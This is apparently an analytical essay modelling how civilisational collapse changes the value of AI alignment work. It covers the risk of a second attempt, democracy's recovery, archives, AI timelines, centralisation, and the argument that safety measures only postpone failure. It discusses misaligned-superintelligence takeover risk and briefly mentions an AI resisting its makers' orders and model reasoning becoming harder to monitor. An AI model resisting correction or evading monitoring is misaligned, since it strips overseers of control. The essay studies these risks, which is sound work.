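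Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster's influence on policy halves every 50 years. A quarter would remain after one century, a sixteenth after two, and practically none after 3,700 years, the upper end of Rodriguez's best guess for recovery. Ruins and written records would slow the loss, but they might also keep old hatreds alive. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, agrees with MacAskill that any gain in wisdom would probably be small, and adds that countries might be more suspicious of each other than before.

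### Poverty, weapons and haste

MacAskill says the second attempt could be riskier because of a depleted environment, worse government, and dangerous technologies that outlast the safety culture around them.

The depletion in Cooper's models could raise the risk through politics, because a poor country has more reason to fight over the remaining resources and more to gain from a technology that might make it rich. The depletion wouldn't make a given system harder to align.

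War may be the greater danger. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that disasters make war more likely, and that war leads governments to develop technology quickly, take more risks and cooperate less. Its evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States employed more than 130,000 people on its bomb during the Second World War. India began its programme after conflict with China, Pakistan after the harsh terms that ended its 1971 war with India, and Israel during its conflicts with its neighbours. By analogy, governments in a violent world would rush to build superintelligence and skimp on safety.

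That seems right about hostile countries in general, but it is only a weak reason to expect a higher risk the second time. A war that causes a collapse may have ended two centuries before the next AI laboratory opens. The essay's example of a reckless race is between the United States and China, so the first attempt may have the same problem. War would raise p₂ above p only if the later world were more hostile than today's.

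Inherited weapons could matter even if the old conflicts had ended. Beckstead notes that people can use and spread existing inventions without being able to make new ones, so a society whose science had stalled might still have its ancestors' biological weapons. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret programme to develop such weapons. Inherited weapons would add to the risk of extinction or another collapse before the society tried to solve alignment again. They would not directly add to the risk of misalignment, but they could make governments more desperate to get superintelligence before their rivals.

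The last reason is that investors would know from the start that AI is profitable, so the earlier investment that Putz expected could happen even if no technical papers survived. The same knowledge would give governments more time to prepare, but preparing is harder than rushing because a single company with enough money can start a race, while an agreement to go slowly needs nearly everyone's cooperation. If ten countries could build advanced AI and each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all ten kept it would be 35 percent.

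### Is the present world doing unusually well?

MacAskill's main reason for expecting a higher risk is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This argument doesn't depend on any of the details above. A runner who has just set a personal best will usually be slower in the next race, because part of the best time was luck. MacAskill thinks society is on track to handle the risk of AI takeover unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If he is right, a repeat should on average go worse, but it should go better if society is actually doing unusually badly.

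A simple formula makes the argument explicit:

p₂ = μ + k(p − μ)

Here μ is the average risk across all the ways history might have gone, p is the risk at the first attempt, and k is the share of the first society's advantage or disadvantage that carries over. In MacAskill's example, p is 5 percent, p₂ is 20 percent and the chance of a setback is 10 percent. He doesn't give a value for μ or k, but an average of 25 percent with a k of a quarter would produce his figures:

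25 + 0.25 × (5 − 25) = 20 percent

The added risk is 1.9 percentage points, as before. If the second attempt were only as risky as the first, the added risk would be about 0.5 points. The next table varies the two unknowns and keeps the risk from the first attempt at 5 percent and the chance of a setback at 10 percent. Each cell shows p₂, then the added risk in percentage points.

| Average risk across histories (μ) | Nothing carries over (k = 0) | A quarter carries over | Half carries over |
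|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% (0.3) | 3.5% (0.3) | 4% (0.4) |
| 25% | 25% (2.4) | 20% (1.9) | 15% (1.4) |
| 50% | 50% (4.8) | 39% (3.7) | 28% (2.6) |

The result depends mostly on μ, which nobody can observe. There is only one history to look at, and people tend to think well of their own society. OscarD remarks that the Romans were probably pleased with their moral progress too. A successful first attempt would also suggest that alignment is easier than people had feared, which would lower p₂ for a reason unrelated to how well society behaved.

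MacAskill gave his opinion in December 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but OpenAI tested for the problem and published the results, which a secret military project might not have done. Dalrymple has become much less worried about extinction, though the reason may have more to do with language models than with the society that made them. If so, any later society that built AI the same way would have much of the same advantage.

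None of this shows how a typical civilisation would do, so it bears on p much more than on μ. Suppose somebody raised p from 5 percent to 15 percent because of the year's events and left μ at 25 percent. If k is a quarter, p₂ would rise only from 20 percent to 22.5 percent. The added risk would stay at about 1.9 points, but as a share of the first attempt's risk it would fall from 38 percent to 13 percent.

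Surviving alignment research can be more valuable if the second attempt is riskier. If the research cut the later risk by a tenth, it would remove 2 percentage points from a risk of 20 percent but only half a point from a risk of 5 percent. This holds if the later society is in danger because it is unlucky or lacks knowledge, but a society endangered by reckless leaders may ignore the research or never read it.

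### Democracy after a collapse

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that a catastrophe could destroy the existing democracies, and that the world is more democratic today than it would be in most reruns of history. He also expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to moral argument. Ten years earlier, Beckstead had feared that open societies would lose power relative to authoritarian ones. He thought misaligned superintelligence would be a significantly greater risk if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

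Beckstead's case relies heavily on the lack of precedents. By the estimates he uses, the Black Death killed 17 to 45 percent of the world's population, but that was before the rapid scientific and social progress of recent centuries. The 1918 pandemic and the two world wars each killed about 5 percent or less. Nobody knows exactly what caused that progress, or whether it would survive a much larger shock. All this is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't show that values would be worse after such a shock.

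OscarD disputes the idea that a nuclear war would hit democracies hardest. North America and Europe would suffer badly, but so would Russia, China, the Middle East and much of Africa. The least affected places would probably be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic as a group. OscarD got this list partly by asking language models, though it agrees fairly well with a study that ranked Australia and New Zealand among the island nations most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight. The argument is about nuclear winter and might not hold for a pandemic.

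OscarD also argues that democracies would rebuild first, because inclusive political institutions support long-run growth. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing literature review on societal collapse, gives this some support, reporting that societies with more participation tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions.

But the theory of growth behind OscarD's argument doesn't always require broadly shared power. As Center on Long-Term Risk explains, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson hold that institutions run for the benefit of a small group can also produce growth while an economy is far from the technological frontier. A society rebuilding from old books and machines would be in that position for most of its recovery. OscarD also considers technology more inevitable than democracy, since military rivalry forces countries to adopt technology,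 and cites China as a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy.

To estimate how often democracy arises independently, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each for how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. OscarD then quickly checked the borderline cases. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently in about four: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. OscarD concluded that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

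Arithmetic supports that conclusion if one accepts the count of four out of 74, or 5.4 percent. With 12 independent societies, the chance that at least one invents democracy is 49 percent, and with 36 it is 86 percent. But the society that matters most is the one that builds superintelligence. If it were no more likely than the others to have invented democracy, its chance would still be only 5.4 percent.

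OscarD calls the count weak evidence. A hand check of borderline cases would miss a civilisation that Claude had scored badly wrong. Many of the 74 had inherited ideas from Greece, so they couldn't have originated democracy independently, and leaving them out would raise the rate. Athens had slaves and excluded women from politics, so reviving something like Athenian democracy wouldn't restore modern values. OscarD also thinks industrialisation might have produced democracy even without ancient examples, in which case we can infer little from the count about an industrial society. And if a recovery took only decades or a few centuries, people could remember democracy and wouldn't need to reinvent it.

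There is another reason to expect less freedom in a rerun, even if today's world is not unusual. A world with many independent powers probably has more ways to collapse than one under a single government. Suppose half of possible worlds are free and divided, with a 15 percent chance of collapse, and half have one authoritarian government, with a 5 percent chance. Three-quarters of the worlds that collapse will have been free, but if history starts again at random, only half of their successors will be free.

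Informal guesses about the overall effect vary widely. The forum question *odds of recovering values after collapse* asked readers to imagine 100 worlds that lose 90 percent of their people and later regain their technology. One reader expected values to end up worse in 50 of them, similar in 20 and better in 30. Another expected worse values in 69, similar values in 30 and better values in 1. MacAskill himself wrote in December 2025, after others challenged him, that he didn't feel the case for a less democratic future was very strong, and that people have obvious reasons to be biased towards it.

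### What the makers would want from their AI

Worse values would matter even if the later society's engineers were excellent at alignment. If they aligned a superintelligence for a dictator, it would be loyal to the dictator. MacAskill observes that whoever runs the project building the AI must choose either a chain of command or a constitution for it to follow, and that the most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say. Superintelligent labour could quickly make up more than 99 percent of the economy, which might make that board close to a world government.

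A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe if it destroyed most of humanity's potential. Let m be the probability that the second attempt fails through misalignment, and b the probability that an aligned superintelligence instead serves rulers who cause such a catastrophe. Leaving out other causes,

p₂ = m + (1 − m)b

In an invented example where m is 20 percent, p₂ is 28 percent for a society where b is 10 percent and 44 percent for one where b is 30 percent. Each percentage point that alignment research removes from m lowers p₂ by 1 − b points, so research that lowers m by 2 points lowers p₂ by 1.8 points in the first society and 1.4 in the second. If b were close to 1, alignment research would do almost no good, however well it survived.

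Even if democracy eventually returned, it might come too late. Commenting on OscarD's essay, Denkenberger warned that a recovering world could be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, and that even temporarily worse values could become permanent if people built them into advanced AI. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how leaders who are secure in power for ten years can use that time to secure themselves for longer, and AI could make this much easier.

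A collapse could also free people from a tyranny that the first society had established. One commenter on MacAskill's essay noted that the two possibilities would cancel out if free and unfree worlds were equally likely to collapse. Unfree worlds are probably less likely to collapse, because a ruler with permanent control would have fewer rivals to fight and strong reasons to prevent a collapse.

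Some alignment methods would be less useful to a tyrant than others. MacAskill distinguishes between AI that accepts correction from its users and AI that has its own goal of doing good. Methods for making AI that accepts correction help whoever is in charge. An AI with its own goal of doing good might resist a tyrant's orders, and if it reasoned soundly about ethics, it might correct some of its makers' mistakes. But rulers with bad values would have little reason to build one. MacAskill doubts that even today's companies will make AI with real moral uncertainty, because they want predictable products.

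OscarD suggests putting moral literature into libraries built to survive a collapse. Nobody knows whether this would change much, but it would be cheap, and survivors might copy such books more willingly than alignment papers.

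## How the timing of the collapse and of the first attempt changes the value of the work

If civilisation collapses after a successful first attempt at alignment, people will have to make a second one. Present alignment work will already have served its main purpose in the first attempt, and any help it gives the second is an additional benefit. A collapse before the first attempt would postpone that attempt, so present work would have value only through what carries over to it.

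### Both kinds of collapse in one formula

MacAskill's formula has no term for a collapse before the first attempt, so let c be the chance of one. Suppose present work lowers the risk of the first attempt by a small amount δ, and the risk of an attempt after a collapse by τδ. As before, p and p₂ are the risks of the two attempts, and q is the chance of a setback after the first succeeds.

If the collapse comes first, only the later attempt takes place, and the work removes τδ from its risk. Otherwise the work can help twice:

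- It removes δ from the risk of the first attempt. Some of the civilisations this saves will later collapse and fail the second attempt, with probability q · p₂, so the lasting gain is δ(1 − q · p₂).
- A second attempt happens with probability (1 − p)q, and the work removes τδ from its risk.

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

value of the work = δ{(1 − c)[(1 − q · p₂) + (1 − p) · q · τ] + c · τ}

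Suppose p, p₂ and q are all 10 percent and c is 5 percent. The work is then worth 0.94δ if nothing carries over, 0.95δ if τ is 0.1, and 1.08δ if everything carries over. So even if a collapse destroyed all alignment research, the research would keep about 94 percent of the value it would have in a world without collapses. The possibility of collapse makes the work more valuable only if the carry-over τ exceeds about 0.44.

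The formula multiplies τ by c + (1 − c)(1 − p)q, the chance that anyone makes an attempt after a collapse. With these numbers, that chance is 13.6 percent.

The formula assumes that survivors always rebuild and that they make only one later attempt. If they had a 95 percent chance of rebuilding, the multiplier would fall to 12.9 percent, and allowing for further setbacks would raise it by about a tenth. The formula also uses the same τ and p₂ whether the collapse comes before or after the first attempt. That assumption is harder to defend, and it affects what an archive should contain.

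### What an archive would be worth

If all alignment work together lowers the risk of the first attempt by 5 percentage points, raising τ by 0.1 saves 5 × 0.1 × 0.136, or about 0.07 points. Researchers could achieve the same by lowering the risk of the first attempt by another 0.07 points, which is 1.4 percent of the 5-point reduction. So an archive that raised τ this much would be as good a use of money as the average alignment project if it cost 1.4 percent of the field's total spending. The next alignment project is probably less productive than the average one, so spending somewhat more than that on the archive could be justified.

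Few archives could raise τ by 0.1, though. In the earlier worked example, the records had a 30 percent chance of reaching the later researchers. Raising that to 100 percent would add about 0.1 to τ, or only 0.05 if old research is most useful in the cases where people would also rediscover it most easily. A more realistic archive might raise the chance from 30 to 40 percent. That would add 0.007 to 0.015 to τ and lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.005 to 0.01 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. This would still be a very good return on the cost of a few bookcases of paper, provided the papers didn't also speed up the later society's AI development.

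Of the 13.6 percent chance of a later attempt, 5 percentage points come from collapses before the first attempt and 8.6 from collapses after it. Early collapses make up a much larger share if the first attempt is very dangerous. If p is 90 percent, the total is about 6 percent, and five-sixths of it comes from early collapses, because so few civilisations survive the first attempt and then collapse.

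A success is also evidence of how hard alignment is. If that evidence halved the estimates of both the second attempt's risk and how much of that risk research could remove, early collapses would account for slightly more than half of the archive's value, even with p at 10 percent.

On the other hand, an archive made after people had aligned a superintelligence could include a record of how they did it, which would be much more useful than anything an archive made today could hold. Whoever looks after the archive should plan to add that record as soon as it exists.

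### An early or a late first attempt

The chance that a collapse comes first depends on how long humanity takes to build superintelligence, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people should take a wide range of dates seriously because of this disagreement. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

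Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives a 10 percent chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has put his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045. These milestones differ from each other, and neither is exactly the first attempt to align a superintelligence, so the dates are only a rough guide.

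The table uses Cooper's toy figure of a 0.2 percent chance per year of a catastrophe that destroys industrial civilisation, counted from 2026. The other probabilities are 10 percent, as before.

| Date of the first attempt | Chance that a collapse comes first | Value of present work if τ is 0.1 | Points saved by raising τ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (Kokotajlo's median) | 0.8% | 0.99δ | 0.05 |
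| 2038 (Ord's median) | 2.4% | 0.98δ | 0.06 |
| 2045 (Erdil's median) | 3.7% | 0.97δ | 0.06 |
| 2126 (late end of Ord's interval) | 18% | 0.84δ | 0.13 |

Someone who plans only for a median date will underestimate the chance of an early collapse. Weighting the two ends of Ord's interval at 30 percent each and the median at 40 percent gives an average chance of about 6.6 percent, nearly three times the chance at the median. More than four-fifths of that average comes from the late end.

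The yearly risk may not be constant. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, suggests that the years just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous. AI might help people design pathogens before it helps anyone stop them, and great powers might be most likely to fight when one seems about to pull ahead. If most of the danger lies in those last few years, whenever they come, a later first attempt mainly adds safer years beforehand, and c depends less on the date of that attempt.

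In the note, Taylor and MacAskill compare how much good a person's work would do, which they call its "leverage", in three scenarios where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. They estimate that this future is worth 29 to 54 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It is worth less in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 one, because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed the ranking of the scenarios.

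These differences are rough figures, but they are far larger than the effect of collapse on the value of present work. In the table, that value falls by only about 1 percent when the first attempt moves from 2030 to 2038. The possibility of collapse is therefore a poor reason to prefer working on one date over another.

In the note, MacAskill also puts the expected loss from catastrophes other than takeover at around 3 percent of the future's value. Half of that comes from extinction, and half from having to repeat the dangerous period or from a worse course of history afterwards. If a setback reduces the future's value by a tenth on average, the 1.5 percent loss implies a 15 percent chance of a setback. The implied chance is lower if setbacks do more damage because the later society has worse values.

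### What a half-solved problem leaves behind

If the first attempt came later, people would know more about alignment by then. Forethought points to eight or eighteen more years of science, mathematics and philosophy, and to the effective altruism community's historical growth of 10 to 25 percent a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. A possible disadvantage is that developers may have moved on from today's language models, which may be unusually easy to align.

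If a collapse then interrupts the work, the survivors inherit part of a solution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has a model that can show what part of a solution might be worth. It follows AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment is

(h + k · speed) · e^(−S)

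Here h is the danger from using systems of a given capability, k is the danger from training more capable ones, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the danger at every later stage by 0.36. At full speed the whole period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Gan took both figures from a published scenario and stresses that they are illustrative.

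Gan doesn't consider collapse, but the formula extends easily to a case where some share of one year's safety knowledge reaches a later society, which then goes through the same period at full speed.

| Share of the knowledge that arrives | Danger multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% |
| A tenth | 0.90 | 71% |
| Half | 0.60 | 56% |
| All | 0.36 | 39% |

In this model, half the knowledge provides about half the benefit. This result assumes that the benefit grows steadily with knowledge. If a superintelligence is safe only when researchers have every piece of the solution, half the pieces may be almost useless by themselves, although they would still shorten the search for the rest.

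The same model can test whether slowing down is worthwhile when a collapse might happen in the meantime. With three competing laboratories, a common limit on the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. Suppose the risk of collapse during those years were as high as 5 percent a year, and that any later society started with no safety knowledge and raced. A collapse would interrupt the slow approach a quarter of the time, and the total risk would be about 22 percent, still far below 75 percent. In the model, however, extra months would add risk if the danger came only from having systems in use and didn't grow with their capability.

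### A world that is nearly through

Let V be the expected value of the world once humanity has safely made the transition to superintelligence. One of MacAskill's commenters pointed out that if the transition carries a 10 percent existential risk, the world today is worth 0.90V. Extinction after the transition would therefore destroy about 11 percent more expected value than extinction before it. The commenter considered this difference large enough to take into account, but not huge.

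For collapses that people recover from, the difference is much larger. Suppose alignment research has cut the risk of the first attempt from 15 percent to 10, and only a twentieth of that improvement would survive a collapse. The later society would face a risk of 14.75 percent, so its world would be worth about 0.85V. A collapse today would lower the world's value from 0.90V to 0.85V, and a collapse after a success would lower it from V to 0.85V. On these figures, the later collapse destroys about three times as much long-term value. (The people killed matter equally in both cases.)

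The loss from a collapse grows as humanity gets further through the dangerous period, because people would have to repeat more of it. The loss also grows as alignment research improves, even before the first attempt, because there is more research to lose. In this calculation, an early collapse would cause only a delay if research had achieved nothing and the later society were no worse than ours.

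The commenter was describing how valuable it is to prevent a setback, before considering cost and difficulty. An aligned superintelligence might prevent most setbacks without much help. A donor who paid for work to prevent them might then add very little, even though far more would be at stake.

### Saving money for later

MacAskill concludes that the possibility of later setbacks gives philanthropists more reason to keep some money until after superintelligence arrives. That money could pay for defences against pandemics and war, or help a society recover. If the arrival of superintelligence were the last great danger, philanthropists should spend nearly everything before it.

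This is a fairly weak argument for saving under the formula. If all the risks are 10 percent, removing a percentage point from p, the risk in the first attempt, lowers the total risk by 0.99 points, while removing one from q, the setback risk, lowers it by 0.09. To lower the total risk as much, money saved for later would have to remove 11 times as many points from q as it could remove from p now. An endowment growing by 7 percent a year would take about 35 years to grow elevenfold.

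Another commenter noted that aligned AI would probably generate enormous resources, so today's savings might be a tiny part of the total. A collapse that destroyed those resources would probably destroy the savings too. Even if gold in a vault survived, it couldn't buy a chip factory that no longer existed.

The choice also depends on when the first attempt comes. If it is only a few years away, work on it has to happen now, while work for later dates can wait unless it takes a long time. Forethought adds that there are few ways to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, because new projects need time to find and train staff. It therefore recommends that funders plan for around 2035, and that researchers who already know the field give more weight to earlier dates. Ord, also writing for Forethought, gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. A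 refuge that took five years to build would then be ready in time in about four cases out of five, so a short median forecast is no reason to rule it out.

### Fewer centres of power

MacAskill also argues that Sisyphus risk modestly favours a world where one broadly trusted coalition controls the leading AI and most of the means of force. In such a world, fewer governments could start a global war, and it would be easier to retire dangerous technologies. If this lowered q from 10 percent to 4 percent, with the other risks at 10 percent, total existential risk would fall by 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.54 percentage points.

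That gain would be easy to lose, because a bid for dominance could provoke a nuclear strike, an objection raised earlier. Rivals might also sabotage the leading project through cyberattacks or attacks on its data centres. If the bid had a 6 percent chance of causing a collapse after the first success, q would return to about 10 percent.

Tyranny could also cancel the gain. MacAskill's figures in the January 2026 Forethought note imply about a 20 percent chance, in the 2027 scenario, that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. The note assumes that this would make a near-best future very unlikely. If a push for central control raised the chance of such concentration by one percentage point, the harm could outweigh the benefit of the drop in q.

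It is also unclear whether one superintelligence is safer than many. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a toy model in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. Suppose each superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of being aligned (a figure chosen here for illustration). A world with one then has an 80 percent chance of going well, while in a world with many, about 80 percent of them would be on humanity's side. If they bargained over resources instead of fighting, humanity could expect about 80 percent of everything. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer that to an 80 percent chance of getting everything. But the AI systems might fight, a few misaligned ones might be able to kill everyone, and alignment might make the aligned ones weaker.

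### If failure is certain

In the cases considered so far, alignment work either helps or makes no difference, except that it might speed up AI. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that, under certain assumptions, safety measures make things worse because they postpone a failure until AI is powerful enough to do more damage.

They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle. The argument about AI has four premises:

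1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things go worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

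The reasoning holds even if there is some doubt about the first premise. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 100. If safety work prevents an early failure that was certain to happen but creates a 5 percent chance of a late one, the expected harm rises from 1 unit to 5.

Optimists reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, which isn't needed to cause damage. And even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect accidents, but they don't make a final disaster certain. For example, if the yearly risk were 1 percent and halved every year, the total risk over all future years would be about 2 percent.

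Another reply is to make the fall less harmful, as a net under the cliff would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures rely on the same fallible people, can't bring back the dead, and may also delay the failure. They accept that measures like handles on the rock face, which both prevent falls and slow them, could be a good idea. An archive or a refuge is more like the net, because it helps people after a disaster. It does little to let AI developers go further before one, so the argument hardly counts against it.

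A third group of critics wants to count every disaster, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this objection with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is plainly right if the other two attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure later AI disasters would happen anyway. A small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a large one, and AI that seems safe might attract more money and bring the large one sooner.

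An AI failure bad enough to destroy industry but too weak to cause extinction would be a useful test of this disagreement. By the argument's logic, letting this happen now could be better than risking a worse failure later. But the collapse would only postpone the first attempt. If the survivors' descendants faced the same risk, billions of people would have died for a delay. If everyone who builds advanced AI is certain to fail, the descendants would fail too. The early failure improves humanity's long-term prospects only if the descendants handle AI better or never build it. This is a weak hope, because lessons tend to fade over the centuries that a recovery might take.

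A smaller accident that left governments and laboratories standing would teach people more than a collapse would. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss "accident leveraging", which means working hard for a ban on dangerous AI after an accident. They stress that the proposal does not support causing accidents. People can prepare to use an accident as a warning and still take measures that might prevent it.

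The second premise is also weaker when AI is very powerful. Once AI can kill everyone, more power can't make a failure much worse, unless the AI would keep people alive to suffer. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only up to a level of AI power that might be fatal. Beyond that level, each year of delay is beneficial.

A method that makes today's models reliable enough to sell, but won't work on a superintelligence, could bring more powerful systems sooner without making them safe. RLHF may be partly like this. Methods that would still work on a superintelligence don't fit the third premise in the same way, because they could prevent the collapse.
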